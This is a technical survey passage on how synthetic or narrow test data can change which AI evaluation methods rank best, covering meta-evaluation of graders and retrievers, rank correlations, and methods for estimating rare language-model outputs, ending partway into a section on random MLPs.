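# Whether synthetic or narrow test distributions change which AI evaluation methods look best

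## What it means to rank evaluation methods

An *evaluation method* is a procedure that takes an AI system or its outputs and returns a score, an estimate or a verdict. Examples include counting correct answers on a fixed list of questions, having one model grade another's output, running a detector over conversations to look for attacks or lies, and estimating from a small sample how often a model will do something rare. There are usually several methods for the same task, and their results disagree, so researchers test the methods themselves and publish which one did best. The data for these tests are often artificial, or cover few kinds of input, model or error, and the method that does best on them may not do best in actual use.

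Suppose a school is choosing between two programs for marking essays. A teacher marks a hundred essays by hand, both programs mark the same essays, and the school buys the program whose marks are closer to the teacher's. This trial is a *meta-evaluation*, a comparison of evaluation methods against a trusted answer. The teacher's marks are the *reference answer*, which the school treats as correct even though the teacher may have made mistakes. In other meta-evaluations, the reference might be a very large sample. The hundred essays come from a population, such as practice essays from one afternoon, called the *test distribution*. The essays that the program will mark in the coming years form the *target distribution*, which may differ from the test distribution.

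Human judgments are usually the standard for checking automatic evaluations of generated text, images and speech. *A Survey of Automatic Evaluation Methods on Text, Visual and Speech Generations* (2025) defines meta-evaluation as checking whether an automatic method correlates with human judgments.

A test distribution is *synthetic* when a rule or a model generates the cases, rather than people collecting them from real use. Synthetic cases are useful because they cost little, they can be made before a product has any users, and sometimes the correct answer is known by construction. But if a language model wrote the school's hundred essays, grader A might win only because it handles language-model prose well. A *rank reversal* occurs when A beats B under one condition and loses to it under another.

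### Ranking systems and ranking methods

Most research on whether rankings carry over from one dataset to another concerns rankings of AI systems. Ranking the methods used to evaluate those systems is a different task, but the two are easy to confuse.

*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) uses one notation for comparing systems and comparing metrics, with machine translation as its example. Several systems translate the same inputs, and a human and an automatic metric F each score every translation, with Y denoting the human score. To compare two systems, one estimates the average difference between their human scores, E[Y₁ − Y₂]. To compare metrics, one uses a meta-metric, a function that takes all the pairs of human and metric scores and returns a single number for each metric, and ranks the metrics by that number. The translation systems are only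 test material in this second comparison, so a meta-evaluation can be narrow in its choice of systems as well as in its choice of inputs.

The ranking also depends on the choice of meta-metric. Many common meta-metrics measure agreement with human scores. Gao and colleagues propose one that measures how much human labour a metric saves when an evaluator combines its scores with a few human ones, and it is equivalent to an average of squared correlations. Squaring discards the sign, so a metric that reliably scores the worse translation higher can do well on it, while any measure of agreement would put that metric near the bottom. The order of the metrics can therefore change even when the data stay the same. Measuring how a new distribution affects a ranking requires holding the meta-metric and the kind of reference answer fixed.

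### How far two orders agree

Researchers usually measure the agreement between two rankings with a *rank correlation*, a number from −1 (one order is the reverse of the other) to 1 (the orders are identical). There are two common versions.

Five methods might rank ABCDE on the test distribution and BACED on the target distribution. Kendall's coefficient, τ, compares the order of each pair of methods in the two rankings. Of the ten pairs, eight keep their order and two (A with B, D with E) swap, so τ = (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. Spearman's coefficient is based on how many places each method moves. C stays in place and the other four move one place each, so the squared moves add up to 4 and the coefficient is 1 − 6 × 4/(5 × 24) = 0.8.

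Both coefficients are fairly high, even though the winner has changed. The order ACBED also differs from ABCDE by two swaps of neighbours and has the same τ of 0.6 and Spearman coefficient of 0.8, but A is still on top. Both coefficients treat a swap of the top two methods like a swap of neighbours anywhere else, which is a problem for someone who wants to pick only one method. The problem gets worse in a longer list. Among thirty methods, exchanging only the first two leaves τ above 0.99.

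### What studies of system rankings have found

The best-known evidence comes from image classification. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) repeated the procedure used to create the test images for ImageNet, long the field's standard benchmark, and ran existing models on the new images. Accuracy fell by roughly 11 to 14 percentage points, but the order of the models barely changed. The relation between old and new accuracy was close to linear (new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points). The model in first place dropped to third and the one in fourth rose to first, but both scored 72.2% on the new images.

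In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) built a dataset of a thousand classes that do not occur in ImageNet, with noisy labels taken from web captions. They trained nine well-known model designs on it from scratch, and the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), a paper on what benchmark scores can validly show, describes the same pattern of large drops in absolute performance and stable rankings. Salaudeen and Hardt warn against extending their result to other uses of benchmarks, such as reading a score as a measure of a model's capabilities.

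Results for text retrieval are more mixed. To compare search engines, researchers need queries and judgments of which documents are relevant to each query, and language models can now supply both. *Synthetic Test Collections for Retrieval Evaluation* (2024) found that the ranking of systems on synthetic queries with human judgments agreed with the ranking on real queries at τ = 0.82. Agreement was 0.86 for a fully synthetic collection, but 0.16 when the synthetic queries had only sparse judgments.

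Two rankings can have a high τ and still disagree about the top systems. *Limitations of Automatic Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Otero, Parapar and Barreiro, 2024) compared rankings from human judgments with rankings from GPT-4's judgments. When the 59 systems in one year's competition were scored on average precision, a standard measure, τ was 0.85, but agreement was 0.43 on a coefficient that gives most weight to the first three or four places. Across all the years and measures studied, some systems moved by more than 40 places. The human and GPT-4 judgments covered different queries, so some of this movement may come from the queries rather than the judge.

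Van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx (2025), in *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?*, tested whether synthetic questions rank retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) systems in the same order as human questions. In RAG, a program searches a document collection and a language model writes an answer from the results. They had GPT-4o write 100 questions with answers for each of four datasets, and used about 100 human questions per dataset for comparison. When the systems differed only in retrieval settings, such as how many passages the search returned, the two rankings were similar, with an average τ of 0.44 to 0.75 depending on the dataset. When the systems differed in the language model that wrote the answers, the average fell to between 0.29 and −0.33. Van Elburg and colleagues suspect that the synthetic questions were simpler and more specific than human ones, and that they may have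 favoured GPT-4o's own style. Agreement also depended on the score used. When only retrieval settings varied, it averaged 0.84 for BLEU, which counts word sequences shared with the reference answer, but 0.08 for a score of how well the search ordered its passages. These results come from comparing four or five systems at a time, without significance tests, and with four systems a single swapped pair changes τ by 0.33.

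*Beyond Benchmark Scores* (Kucia and Gawlik, 2026) also suggests caution about retrieval comparisons. It studied a chatbot for students at a Warsaw university faculty, using 1,851 generated questions and 322 collected from students in a survey, of which only 165 had an answer on an identifiable page. Retrievers were scored by how often the right page appeared among the first five results. On generated questions, a search that combines meaning with keywords beat a search by meaning alone in the same database, 0.896 to 0.849. On student questions it scored 0.527 against 0.545, a difference of three questions in 165. The lead disappeared, but the difference is too small to say that it reversed. The student set hardly separates retrievers, since a rule that ignores the question and always returns the five most requested pages also scores 0.545. The combined search took 2.7 seconds per query against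 1.6, so a team that relied on the generated questions would have accepted a slower search for no measured gain on student questions.

How well a ranking of models holds up on synthetic data can also depend on the task. Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025), in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, had GPT-4-Turbo write new versions of two reading-comprehension tests and ran five models on the human and generated versions. On the test that requires arithmetic over a passage, the models ranked in the same order on both versions when scored by overlap between their answers and the correct ones. On the test about negation, GPT-4o had the lowest accuracy on the human questions and the highest on the generated ones. It was last by a narrow margin, with three of the five models within three points of each other, but its accuracy rose from 69.8% to 84.1%, while that of Llama-3.3-70B,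 the leader on the human questions, barely changed.

System rankings often stay the same when the test data changes, but not always. These experiments don't show whether rankings of evaluation methods are stable, because none of them tested which method comes closest to the truth. A method can rank systems correctly and still score worse than another method on average error. In the school example, a program that gives every essay nine marks too many puts the pupils in exactly the right order, but its average error is larger than that of a program whose marks are off by four in either direction, which may well put some pupils in the wrong order. There is also reason to expect rankings of methods to be less stable than rankings of systems. A harder test tends to lower all the systems' scores together, as the new ImageNet images did. But an evaluation method may lead because it relies on an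 assumption, such as that the errors it has to catch are blatant, which may hold only on the test data.

### The part of the error that can reverse a ranking

A little algebra shows what has to happen for two methods to change places. Write the average error of method m on distribution d as a sum of four parts:

E(m, d) = μ + α(m) + β(d) + γ(m, d)

Here μ is the overall mean error. The method effect α(m) is how much worse or better than average the method is across all the distributions, and the distribution effect β(d) is how much harder or easier than average the distribution is for all the methods. Whatever remains is the *interaction* γ(m, d), the part of the error that depends on this particular pairing of method and distribution. Now subtract B's error from A's on the same distribution:

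E(A, d) − E(B, d) = [α(A) − α(B)] + [γ(A, d) − γ(B, d)]

When we subtract method B's error from method A's on the same distribution, the mean and the distribution effect cancel. The difference in method effects is the same on every distribution. So if A has the smaller error on one distribution and the larger error on another, only the interaction can have reversed their order.

To put numbers on this, let the school's essays come in two kinds. In ordinary essays each paragraph stands on its own. In structured essays the later paragraphs depend on the earlier ones. The graders' average errors, in marks, are:

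| | Ordinary essays | Structured essays | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader A | 2 | 9 | 5.5 |
| Grader B | 3 | 4 | 3.5 |
| Mean | 2.5 | 6.5 | 4.5 |

The overall mean error is 4.5 marks. The method effects are +1 for A and −1 for B, and the distribution effects are −2 for ordinary essays and +2 for structured ones. If these were the only effects, A's error would be 3.5 on ordinary essays and 7.5 on structured ones, B's would be 1.5 and 5.5, and B would win by two marks on both. The interaction accounts for the rest of each error by adding or subtracting 1.5 marks. On ordinary essays it lowers A's error to 2 and raises B's to 3, which puts A ahead.

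An interaction can occur without a reversal. If every error doubled on harder essays, A's error would go from 2 to 4 and B's from 3 to 6. The gap would grow, which is an interaction, but A would still have the smaller error.

Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation*, fitted a similar equation to real scores. In their equation, search systems take the place of the graders above, and the switch from human judges to GPT-4 takes the place of the change of distribution. GPT-4's judgments raised average precision by 0.069 compared with human ones. The increase was 0.032 larger for systems built on GPT models and 0.027 smaller for hybrids of GPT and T5, an older language model. With human judges, the hybrids scored 0.143 higher than the GPT systems, other terms in the equation being equal. With GPT-4 as the judge, the two interaction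 terms reduce that lead to 0.084, so the hybrids still rank higher. This fits Rahmani and colleagues' conclusion that the bias matters more for absolute scores than for comparisons, though they used only one test collection of 82 queries.

Real target distributions are mixtures, so which method the school should prefer depends on the share of structured essays, w. A's mean error is 2(1 − w) + 9w = 2 + 7w, and B's is 3(1 − w) + 4w = 3 + w, so B has the lower error when w exceeds 1/6. With 10% structured essays, A's mean error is 2.7 and B's is 3.1. With 30%, A's is 4.1 and B's is 3.3.

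The crossing share is A's lead on ordinary essays divided by the sum of that lead and B's lead on structured ones, here 1/(1 + 5). A method that wins narrowly on common cases and fails badly on uncommon ones is therefore in a fragile position, and a modest share of the uncommon cases will unseat it. If B's error on structured essays were 8 instead of 4, the crossing share would rise to one half. And if one grader leads on both kinds, no mixture of the two will overturn the result. (Measured errors also carry sampling noise, so in practice the crossing point is a range.)

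### Omitted structure and narrow coverage

A test distribution can hide a reversal of this sort in two ways, and they need different repairs.

*Omitted structure* means that the test distribution lacks a regularity of the target distribution, such as the dependence of one word on the words before it. The school would have this problem if it assembled its test essays from randomly chosen paragraphs. Each paragraph might be realistic, but no essay would have an argument running through it. *Narrow coverage* means that some kinds of case in the target distribution are missing from the test distribution or too rare in it. The school would have this problem if its test essays were real but all came from the youngest class.

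If structured essays are merely rare in the test, the school can correct for it. With a share of 5%, A wins the trial with an overall error of 2.35 to B's 3.05, but the records still show their errors on structured essays, 9 for A and 4 for B. If the school knows that the real share is 30%, it can reweight the results and see that B is the better choice. When the generating process rules structured essays out altogether, the trial never measures those two errors, so reweighting can't recover them. Reweighting also fails when coverage is so narrow that a kind of case never appears, but the school can then collect some of the missing cases. When the generating process omits the structure, the school has to change how it makes the essays.

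The chatbot questions that Kucia and Gawlik collected show both problems. The generated questions had two gaps in coverage. None were about the academic calendar, which was the topic of 7.5% of student questions. Every generated question also had a single page that answered it, because the generator started from that page, whereas nearly half of the student questions had no such page. The difference in wording is closer to omitted structure, though terse questions could also be called a missing kind of case. Students wrote things like "Timetable?" and averaged 6.8 words, while the generator wrote full sentences averaging 15.7. Either way, there would be little to reweight, because a random generated question is longer than a random student question more than nine times in ten.

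A larger sample from the same generator would not have helped much, because a random 165 of the generated questions already covered 93% of the topics in the full set. The other 1,686 questions covered more documents, but none of these questions were about the academic calendar.

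## Estimating rare outputs with independently drawn tokens

If a language model gives a dangerous reply to one input in a hundred million, a test of a few thousand inputs will almost certainly miss it, but users may well run into it once the model is widely used. *Low-probability estimation* means estimating how often an output occurs when it is too rare for ordinary sampling to find. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) sets out this problem for language models and compares four estimation methods.

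The test inputs are strings of tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads. Each token is drawn independently of the others, so the strings lack the structure of prose, and the method that performs best on them might not perform best on prose.

### The task and the scoring

A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, reads a string of tokens and gives every token in its vocabulary a score called a *logit*. Wu and Hilton always took the token with the highest logit as the output, so all the randomness comes from the input. They wanted to estimate Pr[M(x) = t], the probability that a model M outputs a target token t on a random input x.

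They used three small transformers, with one, two and four layers, and eight input distributions with strings of 21 to 34 tokens. They developed the methods on four of these:

- hexadecimal characters (hex)
- capitalised fragments of Python code (camel)
- Python tokens ending with a colon (colon)
- Python tokens starting with "if" (if)

They kept the other four for the final test:

- capitals and punctuation after "He screamed:" or "She screamed:" (caps)
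- English words (english)
- Spanish tokens (spanish)
- a spelling-alphabet prompt such as "A for American R for Return", which ends by asking for a word to go with a random letter (icl, for in-context learning)

Most of the token frequencies came from real text or code. Only the dependence between tokens was missing.

To estimate the reference probabilities, Wu and Hilton ran each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs per distribution and counted how often each token was the model's top output. They randomly picked 256 target tokens from those with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. For hex, the two larger models had only 159 and 135 such tokens, so Wu and Hilton used all of them. Each method could use roughly 2¹⁶ (65,536) model calls. Plain sampling is nearly useless with that many calls, since a token with probability 10⁻⁷ would appear in only about one run out of 150.

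The main score was Itakura–Saito loss. If the true probability is p and the estimate is q, the loss is

L(p, q) = p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

The loss depends only on the ratio of the true probability to the estimate, so a tenfold error adds the same loss for a common token as for a rare one if it is in the same direction. Underestimates are penalised much more than overestimates. A tenfold overestimate gives a loss of 0.1 + 2.3 − 1, or about 1.4, while a tenfold underestimate gives 10 − 2.3 − 1, or about 6.7. The loss is infinite when the estimate is zero, which some of the methods often return. Wu and Hilton therefore calibrated each method before scoring it, by replacing every output x with ax^c + b and choosing a, b and c to minimise the loss. To limit overfitting, they fitted the three constants on all the target tokens except the one being scored.

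### Searching for inputs that trigger the output

Two of the methods use *importance sampling*, which draws inputs from a different distribution where the rare output is more common and then corrects for the change. Suppose a model outputs the target only when the last two tokens are both "x", and each token is "x" with probability 0.001. The target then has probability 10⁻⁶. If we instead make each of these two tokens "x" half the time, a quarter of the samples trigger the output on average. Weighting each of those samples by (0.001/0.5)², or 4 × 10⁻⁶, gives an average of 10⁻⁶ over all samples, which is the correct probability. In general, each triggering sample gets the weight p(x)/q(x), where p(x) and q(x) are the input's probabilities under the original and new distributions. Computing the weight this way requires knowing both probabilities.

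Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) builds the new distribution one position at a time. It begins with a batch of 256 ordinary inputs and uses gradients to estimate how much each possible token at each position would raise the target's logit. It then makes the helpful tokens more likely, in proportion to the exponential of their average contribution, and draws another batch. The final estimate is the average over 256 batches.

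Because ITGIS treats positions separately, it can miss effects that depend on combinations of tokens. Wu and Hilton give the example of a target whose logit is high only when the last two tokens match. ITGIS can make particular tokens more common in both positions, but it can't favour matching pairs in general.

Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) scores whole inputs instead. Its sampling distribution is proportional to p(x) exp(M_t(x)/T), where M_t(x) is the target's logit on the full string and the temperature T controls how strongly the distribution favours high logits. MHIS can't sample from this distribution directly, so it takes a random walk through possible inputs. At each step it picks a position, uses the gradient there to propose a replacement token, and accepts or rejects the change so that the walk visits inputs in proportion to their probability under the distribution.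 It discards the early part of the walk and averages the weighted results from the rest.

### Extrapolating from activations

The other two methods extrapolate to the rare event from the model's internal numbers (its *activations*) or its logits on ordinary random inputs, without searching for an input that produces the target.

Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) records the activations just before the model computes its logits. It rescales them so that different directions are uncorrelated, then splits each activation into two parts, a and b. Part a lies along a single direction chosen for its relevance to the target, and b is the rest. QLD treats the two parts as independent and combines every a with every b. With 65,536 samples, this gives about 4.3 billion artificial activations. The estimate is the share of them that would make the model output the target.

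If the target requires an unusual a and an unusual b, each with probability 1 in 10,000, the sample will contain six or seven of each. That gives about 43 successful pairs among 4.3 billion, so the estimate is 10⁻⁸, even though no real input in the sample triggered the output. The estimate is right only if a and b are independent. Uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other, and if unusual values of a rarely occur together with unusual values of b, QLD will overestimate. When Wu and Hilton gave QLD many more samples, its loss fell but levelled off above that of the importance samplers. They attribute the remaining error to the independence assumption.

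Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD) is a simple baseline. It measures how far the target's logit is below the highest logit, fits a normal distribution to that gap, and calculates from the fit the probability that the target's logit is the highest.

### How the four methods ranked

Across all models and distributions, MHIS had the lowest loss, followed by ITGIS, QLD and GLD. GLD was barely better than predicting the same well-chosen constant for every target, which had a loss of 2.57. The average losses below come from Wu and Hilton's results for the three models.

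| Distribution | GLD | QLD | ITGIS | MHIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hex | 2.45 | 2.40 | 2.34 | 1.66 |
| camel | 2.33 | 2.26 | 1.74 | 2.13 |
| colon | 2.76 | 1.95 | 1.88 | 1.37 |
| if | 2.39 | 1.63 | 1.32 | 1.21 |
| *Development mean* | 2.48 | 2.06 | 1.82 | 1.59 |
| caps | 2.61 | 2.28 | 1.82 | 1.80 |
| english | 2.22 | 1.39 | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| spanish | 2.44 | 1.63 | 1.47 | 2.22 |
| icl | 2.39 | 2.33 | 1.58 | 0.94 |
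| *Held-out mean* | 2.41 | 1.91 | 1.50 | 1.53 |
| *Overall mean* | 2.45 | 1.98 | 1.66 | 1.56 |

Wu and Hilton describe the results on the two halves as qualitatively the same. The broad order was the same, with both importance samplers beating QLD and QLD beating GLD in each half. The top two methods swapped places, but ITGIS led by only 0.03 on the held-out half, which is too small to mean much with four distributions.

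The agreement is good evidence that the methods weren't tuned too closely to the development data. It is much weaker evidence about real text, because both halves consist of independent tokens and so can't show whether dependence between words would change the ranking.

The ranking of the individual methods varied even among these distributions. Across the 24 combinations of model and distribution, the two importance sampling methods, MHIS and ITGIS, were best in twelve and eleven, and QLD, which uses activation extrapolation, was best in one. Importance sampling did better than activation extrapolation on average, but on the Spanish tokens, one of the eight distributions, MHIS did worse than QLD with all three models. This was also true when Wu and Hilton scored the methods by the squared difference in log probability.

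Which method did better also depended on model size. ITGIS beat MHIS in the one-layer model, 1.37 to 1.55 (lower is better), but lost to it in the four-layer model, 1.92 to 1.48. Wu and Hilton think this is because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens, which ITGIS can't represent well. The results on the spelling-alphabet prompts fit that explanation. The correct continuation of these prompts depends on both the final letter and the word that followed the same letter earlier. ITGIS won on them in the one-layer model, 0.80 to 1.23, but in the four-layer model MHIS scored 0.55 and ITGIS scored 2.30, close to the 2.50 of a constant guess.

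### A fifth method

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) uses the same models, distributions and reference probabilities to compare ITGIS, MHIS and QLD with a new method, Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting (GA-AMLS). GA-AMLS works on activations, as QLD does, but reaches the rare event in stages.

GA-AMLS scores each activation by the target token's logit minus the highest other logit, so the model outputs the target once the score reaches zero. It starts with 2,000 activations from ordinary inputs and sets a threshold that about 40% of them pass. It discards the rest, copies the survivors until there are 2,000 again, and moves each copy in 900 small random steps, rejecting any step that would take the score below the threshold. Then it sets a higher threshold and repeats. The estimated probability is the product of the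 shares that passed at each stage. At 40% a stage, it takes about 23 stages to reach a probability of 10⁻⁹.

The random steps need a description of which activations are plausible, so that they don't reach activations no input could produce. Parulekar and Liu use a Student-t distribution, which makes extreme values more likely than a normal distribution does, and they treat the rescaled coordinates as independent. GA-AMLS therefore also relies on an independence assumption, and its estimate can be wrong when the assumed distribution doesn't match the real activations. It takes 300 to 400 times as long per target as QLD and 3 to 7 times as long as the importance samplers, so the comparison doesn't hold computing time fixed.

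### A reversal caused by the loss function

On the rarest tokens, ITGIS and MHIS often returned exactly zero because they never found an input that triggered the output. Parulekar and Liu wanted to score these raw outputs without calibrating them, so they needed a loss that stays finite at zero. With p again the true probability and q the estimate, their Shifted-Power Bregman (SPB) loss is

L(p, q) = p^(α−2) ∫ₚ^q (t − p)(t + ε)^(−α) dt

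The small constant ε keeps the loss finite, and the parameter α controls how it weighs overestimates against underestimates. At α = 1.5, a tenfold overestimate and a tenfold underestimate both give a loss of about 3. At α = 2 and ε = 0, the formula becomes the Itakura–Saito loss, which penalizes underestimates much more than overestimates.

Changing α reversed the ranking of the two activation methods. GA-AMLS had a lower loss than QLD in 20 of the 24 combinations of model and distribution at α = 1.5, but QLD had the lower loss in all 24 at α = 2. Both comparisons used the same inputs, models and estimates, so the reversal comes entirely from the change in the loss.

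A small invented example shows how the choice of loss can change which method looks better. Method A estimates the probabilities of five tokens and gets each one ten times too high. Method B gets four exactly right and the fifth a hundred times too low. Under squared error in natural log probability, A averages 5.3 and B averages 4.2, so B does better. Under Itakura–Saito loss, A does better, averaging 1.4 to B's 18.9, because B's one underestimate has a loss of 94.

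QLD resembles method A and tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. GA-AMLS is closer to the truth on average, but its errors vary more from token to token and include some severe underestimates. Parulekar and Liu conclude that the choice should depend on the use. Auditors looking for catastrophic failures might prefer a method that tends to overestimate, while GA-AMLS suits uses where false alarms are a serious problem.

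That advice needs care because the errors can be very large. For the one-layer model on the colon distribution, QLD's loss at α = 2 was 5.32 and GA-AMLS's was 11.35. QLD would have that loss if every estimate were about 550 times too high, and GA-AMLS would have its loss if every estimate were about 15 times too low. An auditor might reasonably prefer GA-AMLS despite its higher loss.

### What calibration hides

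The two papers also disagree about importance sampling. In Wu and Hilton's results both importance samplers beat QLD on average, while Parulekar and Liu found that both lost to QLD by a wide margin at either value of α. Here are the scores for the one-layer model on the colon distribution:

| Method | Calibrated, Itakura–Saito | Raw, SPB with α = 2 | Raw, SPB with α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MHIS | 1.03 | 14,300 | 127 |
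| ITGIS | 1.22 | 62,000 | 279 |
| QLD | 1.28 | 5.32 | 58.2 |
| GA-AMLS | not tested | 11.35 | 6.24 |

The first two columns use nearly the same loss, so most of the difference between them probably comes from calibration. Calibration removes any consistent error. If a method's estimates are always exactly ten times too high, the fit divides them by ten and the method gets a perfect score. Calibration also helps with estimates of zero, because the constant b replaces each of them with a small positive number. That number is likely to be a decent guess, since the fit uses the fact that every target in the test has a probability between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵.

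Raw scores have the opposite problem: a few estimates of zero can decide the ranking. At Parulekar and Liu's setting for α = 2, an estimate of zero has a loss of about 3,000 when the true probability is 10⁻⁹ and about 30 million when it is 10⁻⁵. These losses depend on ε. When Parulekar and Liu varied ε over four orders of magnitude, the importance samplers' losses fell steeply as ε grew, and at the largest values their position relative to the other methods changed. The main comparisons between GA-AMLS and QLD held over nearly the whole range.

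The two papers measure different things. Calibrated scores measure how much information a method's outputs contain about the true probabilities, given a set of similar tokens whose probabilities are already known. Raw scores measure how close the uncalibrated outputs are to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu argue that raw scores are more relevant to practice, because someone who needs to estimate a rare probability won't have hundreds of true values to calibrate against. This seems right, although an evaluator could calibrate on more common outputs, whose probabilities ordinary sampling can measure, and then apply that calibration to rare ones. Neither paper scores the methods that way.

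The method with the best raw score can still perform poorly in absolute terms. In Wu and Hilton's one-layer test, a single constant scored 2.78 on the colon distribution, better than either activation method's raw score at α = 2. Choosing that constant requires the true probabilities, so it isn't a practical alternative.

The numbers are also hard to compare directly because the QLD code changed. Parulekar and Liu found and fixed a bug in the public code, which had treated some valid activations as invalid when searching for the direction of part a. The corrected version performs better than the one in the 2024 paper. Wu and Hilton had noticed minor bugs in the same routine but didn't expect them to affect the results. The later comparison used the same input distributions but a different loss, no calibration and different QLD code, so the importance samplers' fall from first to last isn't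 evidence about the input distributions.

### Noise in the reference answers

The reference probabilities are also estimates. A token with probability 10⁻⁹ should appear about 4.3 times in 2³² samples, and that count has a relative standard error of 48%. The error is about 15% at 10⁻⁸ and about 5% at 10⁻⁷. Some of the measured loss on the rarest tokens therefore comes from noise in the reference. Parulekar and Liu note that this noise is small compared with the methods' errors, which often exceed a factor of ten.

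They also repeated the comparison without tokens that had appeared fewer than 20 or fewer than 50 times. At α = 1.5, GA-AMLS no longer beat QLD in every model, and the change was clearest in the two-layer model. But unreliable references don't seem to explain its original lead, because GA-AMLS still beat QLD in all three models among tokens with 50 to 199 appearances, whose reference errors are at most about 14%.

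Which method does better depends on how rare the targets are. In the four-layer model, GA-AMLS scored 18.6 against QLD's 95.3 (lower is better) on tokens that appeared 5 to 19 times, but 30.7 against 9.9 on tokens that appeared at least 2,000 times, which corresponds to probabilities above about 5 × 10⁻⁷. The overall winner at α = 1.5 therefore depends partly on the mix of rare and less rare targets, just as the choice of essay grader depended on the share of structured essays.

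### What natural text would change

The importance samplers, ITGIS and MHIS, require the exact probability of every input they try. This is easy to compute when tokens are independent, because the probability of a string is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A collection of real prompts doesn't include these probabilities, so ITGIS and MHIS could not run on it without changes. QLD, GLD and GA-AMLS could run on it unchanged, because they only use the activations or logits from a sample of inputs.

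To get round this, Wu and Hilton suggest generating the inputs with a second language model. That model can supply the probability of any string, though its text would still be synthetic. ITGIS depends on independent tokens by definition and would need a new design. MHIS could in principle keep its general form, but each step would take more computation. When MHIS replaces a token now, it only has to compare the probabilities of the old and new tokens at that position. In text generated by a language model, changing one token also changes the probability of every token after it.

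Neither paper tested the following predictions, which are based on how the methods work. MHIS would probably become less efficient on generated prose, because most single-word changes make a sentence much less likely and the random walk would reject them. ITGIS would probably degrade more, because it chooses each word separately, and strings made that way are almost never plausible prose. Both predictions suggest that importance sampling would compare less well with other methods on generated prose.

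But the activation methods could also get worse. Real prompts come in distinct kinds, such as code, Spanish and casual conversation, and their activations may form separate clusters. QLD might then combine part of a Python prompt's activation with the rest of a Spanish prompt's, producing an activation that no real prompt would. GA-AMLS has already shown this kind of sensitivity on the hex strings. In a small test with 12 targets per distribution, Parulekar and Liu found that its estimate was at least a thousand times too low for 8% of hex targets with their usual Student-t distribution and for 92% with a normal one. The choice made little difference on the colon and english distributions. A version that let the coordinates take extreme values together had no such failures on hex.

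It is therefore hard to predict whether MHIS would still beat QLD on natural text. Both methods rely on simplifying assumptions that would hold less well there, and their ranking would depend on how much each method's performance dropped. Testing both on increasingly natural text could measure this.

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimated how often prompts cause extremely long or repetitive replies. They needed a prompt distribution with known properties, so they drew random points from a normal distribution and converted them into tokens using a second model's internal representation of its vocabulary. This gives every prompt a definite probability, but the prompts aren't samples of what people write. Eshra and colleagues say that their results shouldn't be read as rates in deployment, and they found that the estimates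 varied substantially with the choice of prompt distribution.

### Later work on real prompts

Other researchers have estimated rare events on real prompts by studying a different problem, which is how often a model's randomly sampled reply to a fixed prompt will be harmful. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimated this for 313 harmful requests and five models trained to refuse them. It used importance sampling, generating replies from an altered copy of the model that is more willing to comply and weighting each harmful reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy.

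This avoids the main obstacle to using importance sampling on natural text, because the prompt's probability isn't needed and the probability of any reply can be computed under both models. Angell and colleagues report that their estimates match those from plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Their reference was 10,000 plain samples per prompt, which would contain only one harmful reply on average if the true rate were 10⁻⁴. The earlier reference had the same weakness.

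Their experiment shows that importance sampling can work with real prompts and full replies, but it doesn't settle the earlier ranking. The experiment compared importance sampling with plain sampling, and Parulekar and Liu treat this as a separate problem because the source of randomness and the event are both different.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different problem, predicting from a limited set of test prompts how often bad behaviour will occur over a much larger number in deployment. It compares two ways of extrapolating to the most dangerous prompts, one based on extreme value theory and the other on a log-normal distribution. The log-normal method underestimated the extremes. Here too, the size of the gap between methods depended on what was being predicted. The log-normal method fell much further behind in predicting the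 share of prompts above a danger threshold than in predicting the risk from the worst single prompt.

The most recent comparison is *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026), which also starts from a fixed prompt. The method generates many replies in parallel and pauses at intervals to copy the partial replies that seem to be heading towards the rare event and drop some of the others. It adjusts the weights so that the estimate stays unbiased. Liu, Didier and colleagues report that it is more efficient and reliable than plain sampling. They also note that it can reuse the same samples if the definition of a harmful reply changes, while methods that draw from an altered distribution, such as Angell and colleagues' importance sampler, may fail because that distribution was aimed at the old definition. Changing the definition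 could therefore change which method looks best, even when the prompts and the model stay the same.

These studies rank other methods on other tasks, so the order of ITGIS, MHIS, QLD and GA-AMLS on natural prompts is still unknown. Parulekar and Liu list realistic prompts, longer outputs and larger models among the things they did not test.

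## Estimating a network's average output when its weights are random

Wu and Hilton tested their methods on artificial inputs. A later comparison from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), the research group to which Hilton belongs, uses artificial networks as well. Their weights are random numbers, and nobody has trained them to do anything. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, estimated the average output of such networks in two ways. *Monte Carlo sampling* runs many random inputs through the network and averages the results. *Cumulant propagation* calculates the average from the weights without running any inputs. (Wilson Wu, the first author, is not the Wu of Wu and Hilton.)

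The networks are multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). Each neuron takes a weighted sum of all the numbers in the previous layer and applies a fixed function to it, usually ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Every layer has n neurons, where n is the network's width. The weights are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2/n, and the inputs are independent standard normal numbers. An estimator gets the weights of one particular network and estimates the average of each output over random inputs. Wu and colleagues then average its squared error over several random networks.

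The mean squared error of Monte Carlo sampling with N samples is the variance of a single output divided by N. This holds for any weights and any input distribution one can sample from.

### One layer at a time

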